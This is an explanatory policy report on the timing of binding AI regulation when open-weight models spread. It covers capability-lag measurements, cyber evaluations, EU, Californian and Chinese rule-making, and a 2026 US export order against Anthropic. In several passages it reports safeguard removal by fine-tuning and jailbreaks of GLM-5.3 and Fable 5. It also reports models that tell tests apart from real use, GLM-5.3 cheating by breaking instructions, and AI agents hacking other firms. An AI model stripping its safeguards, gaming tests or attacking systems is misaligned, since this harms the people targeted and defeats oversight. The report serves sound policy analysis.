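# Early or late AI regulation when model weights can spread first

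## Model weights, binding rules and the problem of timing

Governments can put binding rules on advanced AI quickly, before dangerous abilities appear in models that anyone can download, or they can move more slowly and base the rules on better evidence. They faced a version of this choice with cars, medicines and nuclear power. It is more pressing with AI because a model is a file that can be copied and shared.

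### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples and adjusts those strengths to reduce its errors. The strengths are numbers called weights. A model can have billions or even trillions of them, and they contain almost everything it has learned. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model.

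A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer. Other people use it through a chat application or an interface that sends their requests to computers the developer controls. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has posted for anyone to download. The press often calls such models "open source", but that term overstates their openness, because most releases leave out the training data and training code that an outsider would need to rebuild the model. The omission hardly matters for questions of control, because the weights alone are enough to run the model and change it.

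The developer of a closed model can watch what users ask for, block harmful requests, ban people and send a fix to everybody at once. It loses these abilities once it publishes the weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that a developer of open-weight models can no longer restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. Their account is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, one of the two organisations that developed the framework, is a Chinese company that publishes weights itself and has a commercial reason to play the problem down.

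Safeguards trained into a model, such as refusing dangerous requests, are copied along with its weights. But a user can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. One person can then post the altered version for everyone else. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes sometimes weakens the safeguards too, without the user noticing.

Nobody can recall model weights once they are released. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model from their pages, and Bengio and colleagues grant that this stops many casual misusers, but a determined person can still use a saved copy or find one hosted elsewhere. Licence terms also do little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it. Tse and colleagues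 call release "one-directional" because a developer who keeps a model closed can still release it later, but cannot reverse a release. The theft of a closed model's weights is just as irreversible.

Not every download is dangerous. The largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk of misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Openness lets criminals strip out safeguards, but it also lets academics look for flaws in a model, firms keep sensitive data on their own machines, and speakers of small languages adapt systems that no large company would adapt for them.

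### Binding rules, and what "early" can mean

In this report, a binding rule is a legal duty with a penalty for breaking it. The European Union's AI Act imposes such duties on developers of general-purpose models. So does California's SB 53, which requires developers to disclose safety frameworks and report incidents. Much of what is called AI governance is not binding. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and the guide issued by the member states of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) are both guidance. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) describes the international response to AI as "overwhelmingly non-binding".

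Company pledges are weaker still. In 2025, twelve developers published or updated safety frameworks that describe what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Özcan and colleagues note that when Meta released its most advanced open-weight models that year, it published no assessment of them against its own framework, and the framework did not promise to publish one. Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but the duties it helps companies meet are legally binding.

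Binding rules also may not last. In 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that set reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

A pre-emptive rule is a binding rule that applies before the harm it addresses has occurred. This definition covers at least three points in time. If the concern is a model's ability to coach a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, legislators could act before any model has that ability, when nobody has observed what they are regulating. They could act once a closed model has the ability but before it spreads, when evaluators can test for it and only a few firms hold it. Spread, or diffusion, can happen through publication, theft, independent replication, or distillation, which means training a second model on the outputs of the first. Or legislators could act after the weights are public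 but before anyone has come to harm. Such a rule is still pre-emptive, but it is too late to prevent publication and has to regulate users instead.

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model reaching it. Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. Someone can still do harm with a closed model before the ability spreads to open-weight models. A rule that comes too late for one model may also be in time for the next.

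These distinctions matter because a person can consistently oppose one kind of early rule, such as a law about abilities that no model has shown, and support another, such as a law that takes effect soon after a closed model shows such an ability.

### Three accounts of the timing problem

David Collingridge gave the best-known account of this timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that it has or will have them and must be able to change the technology. These conditions are seldom met at the same time. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) quotes his sentence "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is plain, Collingridge argued, change has become expensive and slow.

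Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today everyone can see these effects, but changing the car means changing everything that has grown up around it.

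Collingridge also proposed a way to deal with the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling found in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on responsible innovation mention the dilemma constantly and seldom engage with his proposal. He advised decision-makers to stop trying to predict, to prefer decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply and undone at little cost, and to keep several technical options open.

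Publishing a very capable model's weights looks bad by that test, because the developer cannot correct it. A statute is also hard to correct once companies and agencies have adapted to it, so Collingridge's advice is a reason to avoid both hasty releases and hasty laws.

Croy objects that keeping a technology easy to correct means paying for monitoring and giving up benefits in the meantime, and that judging how much of this is worthwhile takes some of the foresight Collingridge said nobody has. Croy thinks most technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The electric car of 1990 was new, yet its consequences were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. Advanced AI seems to fall there too, since evaluators can test a model for a particular dangerous ability before release, though not reliably.

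*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) defines the pacing problem as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. As a result, some activities fall under rules written for an older technology, and others under no rules. The mismatch is large in AI because the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

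Bengio and colleagues point out that some existing rules decide which models they cover by the amount of computation used in training. Developers have since learned to get better results by using more computation when the model answers a question, which a training threshold does not count. The legal scholar Bennett Moses argued that the obvious remedy, drafting laws in general, technology-neutral language, fails when the technology keeps changing, and that the goal should be a legal system that can continue to treat technologies fairly as they evolve.

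The most recent account is the "evidence dilemma" of the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment that governments commissioned after a summit in 2023. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues write that evidence is scarce because tests before release poorly predict real-world behaviour, some models can now distinguish tests from ordinary use, and developers keep much of what they know to themselves. The difficulty also affected the report itself. Its first edition came out in January 2025, and later that year Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they had to issue an interim update.

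Governments have regulated other technologies both too early and too late. Chesterman cites American stem-cell research, which fell behind after a moratorium in 2001, as an example of the first, and two decades of inaction over social media as an example of the second. The stem-cell case is a weak example of premature risk regulation, because the moratorium was a victory for religious lobbyists and had little to do with limited evidence about safety. His essay also contains a better example, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, which, read literally, threatened people with prison for sharing a password with their spouse.

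Imagining one obstacle removed at a time can show how the three accounts differ. If a parliament could pass any law in a day, the pacing problem would be gone, but legislators would still not know what the law should say. If they knew every effect of a technology in advance but kept their present procedures, only the pacing problem would remain.

Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma are more alike, but Collingridge worried that a technology would become too entrenched to change, whereas Bengio and colleagues worry that people may be harmed while governments wait. Collingridge also thought early prediction was hopeless. The evidence dilemma concerns a shortage of evidence that governments can reduce, for instance by requiring safety evaluations and incident reports. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to require such measures or have called for them.

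Carvão and colleagues observe that the pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma also aggravate each other, because the period in which change is easy can run out while a legislature is still drafting. Eguiluz and colleagues take the dilemma as a reason for early rules that adapt to new evidence, while Carvão and colleagues warn that detailed mandates for a new technology risk freezing early assumptions into law. Collingridge's premises are compatible with both conclusions, so the dilemma cannot settle the dispute.

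### A drug and a file

Late rules can work for a drug in a way they can't for model weights that have already spread. Thalidomide caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies whose mothers had taken it. The United States responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required rigorous clinical trials for new drugs, and Eguiluz and colleagues credit these rules with laying the foundation of modern drug safety. The law came too late for the affected families, but it could still protect later patients because manufacturers could withdraw the drug and every further dose had to come from a factory.

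Suppose that, instead of a pill, a developer releases a model's weights, and a year later researchers find that the model can coach a novice through making a pathogen. The developer can delete its own copy, hosting sites can take down theirs, and a legislature can demand better testing of the next model, but copies on private disks will still work and can be copied again. Collingridge called late control costly and slow, but no amount of money can restore control over published weights. Control can also be lost much sooner, on the day of release, whereas cars took decades to become entrenched.

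The comparison is imperfect because a recall doesn't remove the formula, and a competent chemist could still make thalidomide. But the chemist needs ingredients and a laboratory for every batch. Someone who has a model's weights needs only a computer big enough to run them, though that is a serious obstacle for the largest models.

Supporters of early action argue that governments should have binding rules in force before a dangerous capability reaches open-weight models. After that, they say, the most effective rule, one that governs release, cannot affect the copies already in circulation. They accept that some early rules will be mistaken, but would rather correct those rules than try to recall released weights.

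People who favour waiting argue that rules written before there is enough evidence will often target the wrong problems, and will burden useful research and competition. They want governments to gather evidence, apply existing laws and build up defences first, then impose new duties once it is clear which risks are real and which measures reduce them.

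## How quickly capabilities reach open-weight models

A rule about releasing weights has to be in force before a dangerous ability reaches an open-weight model, so its supporters need to know roughly how long that takes. Estimates for 2026 range from about two to seven months, partly because the lag varies by ability and partly because people measure it differently.

### Four channels of diffusion

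A capability reaches open-weight models most simply when the developer publishes its model's weights, and the only delay is the one the developer chooses. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, opened its Kimi K3 model to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which left outsiders eleven days to test the model first. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since published the weights, and that under the licence it asks some hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement but exempts internal use.

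The companies with the strongest closed models don't publish the weights, so a frontier ability usually reaches open-weight models only after another developer has caught up and decided to publish its own.

Few people can run a large open-weight model at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of a personal computer. Falling costs are making this less of an obstacle. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. A 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

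In independent replication, a second developer works out how to produce an ability and trains its own model to have it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. The paper splits the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each one. Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 in 2023 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no open-weight model closed that gap until July 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview began the era of reasoning models in September 2024, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched it after eight and a half months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

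Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open-weight models take to catch up halves with each era. Three eras are little evidence for that trend, especially as they chose the starting models by judgement. They also report that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, and if they had started the last era with GPT-5.2, the halving would have disappeared.

Replicating a model's capabilities can take much less computation than the original work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, though it marks the figure as speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored almost as high on Epoch's general index, with under a tenth of the computation. Limited resources still slow replication. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points to the computing power and data that frontier training requires,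 and to how much computing power is available to developers who release their weights, which chip controls try to restrict.

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, is a shortcut to the same end. In 2026 the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points to a possible limit of the method. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with hacking, so a collection of its models' answers would contain few examples of that skill. Kimi K3 is much weaker at hacking than at general tests. This fits the accusation but doesn't prove it, because a model trained less on hacking would show the same weakness. If distillation explains the weakness, a closed developer's safeguards slow the spread of the capabilities they block. A developer can also prevent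 outsiders from distilling a model by never letting them query it.

Theft would eliminate the lag for the thief, and it can happen before the developer has released the model in any form. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Security makes theft harder. File size adds only a little difficulty, because a few terabytes are awkward to move out of a guarded network unnoticed but fit on a pocket-sized disk. A government that stole weights would have good reason to keep them to itself, so a stolen capability might never become public. The estimates below don't allow for theft, so a single public leak of a frontier model would make all of them too long.

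### How researchers measure the lag

The basic way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model's score and find when a closed model first scored as high. Raschka (2026) does this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index designed for comparing models over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No open-weight model had beaten Kimi's score by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out.

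Measuring the lag only on the day an open-weight model is released understates how far open-weight models usually trail, because the lag grows every day until the next release. Epoch AI therefore averages the lag over all the days in a period. It found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months in the first five months of 2026, on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

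The second figure depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model on each day and looks for the latest date on which the closed frontier was "not significantly better". It resamples the benchmark results many times, recalculates the index each time, and counts the open-weight model as level if it wins in at least 5% of the recalculations. This generous rule gives an average lag of four months. The lag rises to six months if the open-weight model's best-estimate score has to be strictly higher.

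Kimi K2.6 shows why the rule matters so much. It scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). But its uncertainty range runs from 148 to 159, so it may have caught up with Gemini 3 Pro or even a newer model.

All these figures give the age of the closed models that open-weight models can match now. A legislator wants to know when an open-weight model will match today's best closed model, and the figures can be used to estimate that only if the pace of catching up stays the same.

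### The lag in cyber capabilities

Hacking is the best-measured dangerous capability, probably in part because a computer can check whether an attack worked. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared two open-weight models with older closed ones on two kinds of test.

The first test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suit a technically trained person who knows little about security, and the eight hardest usually require someone with more than ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task. The second test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps that must be done in order, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs.

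| | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model it matched on the 70 tasks | Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Cost per task, open against closed | $6.12 against $15.17 | $0.28 against $12.50 |
| Result on the simulated attack | Level with Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of one run of the attack | $46 against about $85 | $1.19 against about $85 |

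UK AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, based on GLM-5.2's results. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had put it at six to ten months. It treats the simulated attack as the weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations, and because a model can stall either from lacking the hacking skill for the next step or from losing its way in a long task. An ability may also be much cheaper to use by the time it reaches an open-weight model, judging by the costs UK AISI worked out from advertised prices for tasks that both models always solved.

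The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the British institute's American counterpart, reached a similar result with different tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places the model's cyber abilities level with those of Opus 4.6. The improvement had come quickly. CAISI had found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, an earlier Chinese model, and that cyber was among the areas with small gains.

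The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), using the same simulated network and ExploitBench, a benchmark that gives a model 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, called an exploit, and scores more points the more control the attack gains. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while The Decoder gives an average of 76% for the leading American models. Those models could run any code they chose on the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 could not do so in any.

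On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. UK AISI / CAISI infer that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone gives it access. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They did not convert the result into a lag in months.

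Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks it as the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index and puts it six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The index combines scores from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well models build exploits.

Anthropic's researchers describe a shorter gap. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it calls the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help, and gave access only to selected defenders. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) said that models of similar ability had "now arrived". If Barry's lag is counted back from GLM-5.3's release, it reaches January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced, so by that measure GLM-5.3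 had not quite caught up with it. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Epoch's index is the better guide to the size of the lag.

The size of the lag is a poor guide to the danger, however, because a model half a year behind the frontier can still build working attacks. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model inferred the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. The attacks only required a victim to load a web page.

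### Why the figures disagree

Measures of how far a model is behind the frontier can differ widely, as they do for Kimi K3. It scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite, was 95 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, and fell far short of the frontier at building exploits. These results are consistent because an average over many skills can hide a large weakness in one.

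The choice of benchmarks strongly affects the average. Developers can train towards public tests, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 at 91% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, but scored 42% against 61% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language. Z.ai had said its model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on that private test.

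Open-weight models also seem to lag further on long tasks. For 2025, UK AISI cites a lag of four months on a general index and up to eight months on tests of how long a task a model can finish. It suggests that some developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks and that open-weight models struggle more with long tasks, but does not choose between these explanations. Cheating may distort the scores too. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests by the security company Irregular in which the model broke its instructions, and a score earned that way overstates what the model can do.

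The lag before an ability reaches open-weight models is longer than the published figures if it is counted from when the ability first existed. All the studies start the clock when a closed model becomes available or testable, but its developer may have had it for months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Governments gain from the extra months only if the developer tells them what it has. The published lag is the relevant one for a legislature that learns of an ability on release day.

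Weak elicitation makes the lag look longer than it is. Elicitation is the work testers do to get the best performance out of a model. UK AISI did no special tuning of the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. People who download a model can do more elicitation later. UK AISI reports that in late 2024, the best outside software for steering a model through a task raised success on a programming benchmark by almost 40%. An open-weight model can therefore get closer to the frontier months after its release, without any change to its weights.

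The hardest problem in planning a law is that abilities sometimes arrive in jumps. UK AISI saw some of its largest ever increases in cyber ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The four-month lag it reported in July came from matching GLM-5.2 to closed models from February, before the jump, and it warned that the figure does not predict when open-weight models will match the later gains. Kimi K3 had clearly not matched them in July, though GLM-5.3 came much closer in August. This is only one example, and open-weight developers could take a year or a few weeks to match the next jump, depending on whether it comes from an idea they can copy or from computing power they lack. A law timed to the average lag will be late for any ability that spreads faster.

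### What happens to safeguards

The lag is the time until an ability is available in an open-weight model. After that, people can use the ability without dependable safeguards, because releasing the weights permanently ends monitoring and bans. UK AISI also notes that people who have the weights can often easily undo trained refusals.

Many users won't need to remove a model's safeguards to misuse it. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI set without such wording. CAISI tested the model with its trained safeguards in place and describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but they never got past those of Anthropic's own models with the same techniques. Anthropic's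 test of a rival's product deserves some suspicion, though the result points in the same direction as the two government institutes' findings.

Closed models are not secure either. UK AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested. But their safeguards are improving. For some kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break the later of two models released six months apart. As these safeguards improve, the release of an equally capable open-weight model makes a bigger difference to how easily people can misuse those capabilities.

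### Biology

We cannot assume the cyber figures apply to biology, where a mistake about timing might do the most harm. UK AISI says its cyber results support no inference about other abilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were right, so the test measures the model's willingness to answer, not how far its knowledge lags.

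The lag in biology could be shorter or longer than in hacking. It could be shorter because much of what a novice lacks in biology is knowledge, and the best open-weight models are already close to the closed ones on general science questions. It could be longer because distillation will pass on few dangerous biological answers if closed developers block them. Feedback is also slower in biology. A computer can check thousands of attempted exploits in a day, but someone may have to carry out a laboratory procedure to find out whether it works.

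Evidence about the closed frontier roughly indicates where open-weight models might stand. UK AISI reports that models overtook PhD-level biologists on its open-ended questions in early 2024, and that in late 2024 they began to write laboratory protocols that other AI models graded as feasible. Laboratory trials then confirmed that some of the protocols were workable. UK AISI also compared people without a scientific background who used frontier models with others who had only the internet. The first group had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for viral recovery, a laboratory procedure for producing live virus, though writing a protocol is still a long way from carrying it out.

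If open-weight models lag in biology about as much as they do elsewhere, they reached the late-2024 frontier level some time in 2025. This is an extrapolation rather than a measurement, but it suggests that a rule on releasing weights would already be too late for the abilities frontier models had in 2024, and could still matter for those that closed models have gained since.

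## How long binding rules take

Rule-making delay is the time between the decision to regulate and the day a rule binds and a regulator can enforce it. It usually has five stages. Officials draft a text, and a legislature amends and passes it. Engineers may then have to write technical standards, because a company can't tell from a phrase like "an appropriate level of accuracy" what to build. The law applies from a later date, so companies can prepare, and a regulator first uses its powers some time after that. These stages can overlap, and one slow stage can hold up the others.

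### The EU AI Act

The European Commission published its plans for AI in a white paper in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, agreed its position on 6 December 2022. The European Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, and the two reached a deal that December, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024). Parliament approved the final text in March 2024. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital laws around the world, dates the Council's adoption to 21 May, 37 months after the proposal. The Act entered into force that August, but almost none of its duties applied yet.

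The EU's 2021 proposal had no duties for developers of general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, mostly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release. That is probably the fairest measure of how quickly the EU responded to something it had not foreseen, although the EU had the advantage of a bill already well under way.

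For the first year, nobody could enforce these duties. The Commission's AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and ask it to withdraw a model from the market.

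The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to over 30 recipients, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. In October, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents.

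Late technical standards delayed a different part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. The Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023, a year before the law passed, and wanted them by April 2025. According to the Council of the EU, the Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the rules were due to apply. In CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies announced emergency measures, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Even with these measures, they were aiming for the last quarter of 2026.

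Companies would therefore have had to obey the rules before they could read the standards that explained how. The Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025, and the amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The second date is more than seven years after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The postponement took eight months to become law, although the EU had fast-tracked it.

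The EU avoided the problem for general-purpose models by using its Code of Practice in place of standards. Experts began drafting the code in September 2024, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, two months late but three weeks before the duties applied.

### California and China

California legislates faster. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses had passed it by the end of August. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut down the copies they controlled, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Most of it would have applied from January 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models according to their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that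 it was not based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they reported in June 2025. Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January to protect whistleblowers and set up a public computing cluster. In July he drew on the experts' report to add the disclosure and reporting duties. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists the law as in force from January 2026. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

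California's SB 53 took almost 12 months from introduction to taking effect, or almost 23 counting the 11 months the state had spent debating frontier models before the bill was introduced. Its disclosure duties took less than six months from amendment to taking effect, but only because legislators had spent the previous year on SB 1047. SB 53 is also weaker than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, because it does not forbid any release.

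China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, was quicker than either. It published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023 and had them in force by 15 August. It acted under existing laws on data and network security, so it needed no vote in the legislature. Developers must pass a security assessment and file their model with the agency before they offer it to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, and they take this as evidence that an industry can move fast even with review before release.

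### The export order of June 2026

The fastest case followed an attempt at a voluntary system. On 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. It offered Fable 5 to the public with filters meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

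Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either version, inside or outside the United States.

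In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

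Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation also allows the Commerce Department to tell a single company, by letter, that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick gave this risk as his reason. Anthropic complained that he gave no specifics, and it concluded that the real cause was the Amazon report.

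Neither provision fitted well. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but the order covered every foreign national. It was also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything, since a person who prompts Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

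The government's best reply is that access to a model amounts to a transfer, because foreign laboratories can copy the model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with a comparison to compiled software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled version, yet the regulations do not treat giving the compiled version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Giving someone the weights would probably count as an export, because the weights are the technology.

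Other critics objected to how the department had reached its decision. The department issued the order in secret, and the public could not read it until Bloomberg published it four days later. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked whether the department had followed the notice procedure in the 2018 Act, whether it had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, what would persuade it to lift the order, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability.

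Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

The department lifted the order in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". He withdrew the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

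In return, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. It offered officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff and computing power to help test them, and prompt warning of serious ways to get around its safeguards.

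Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back. Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and gave other developers no standard to meet. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that the customer dropped its lawsuit once the models returned, so the court in that case never ruled on whether the order was lawful.

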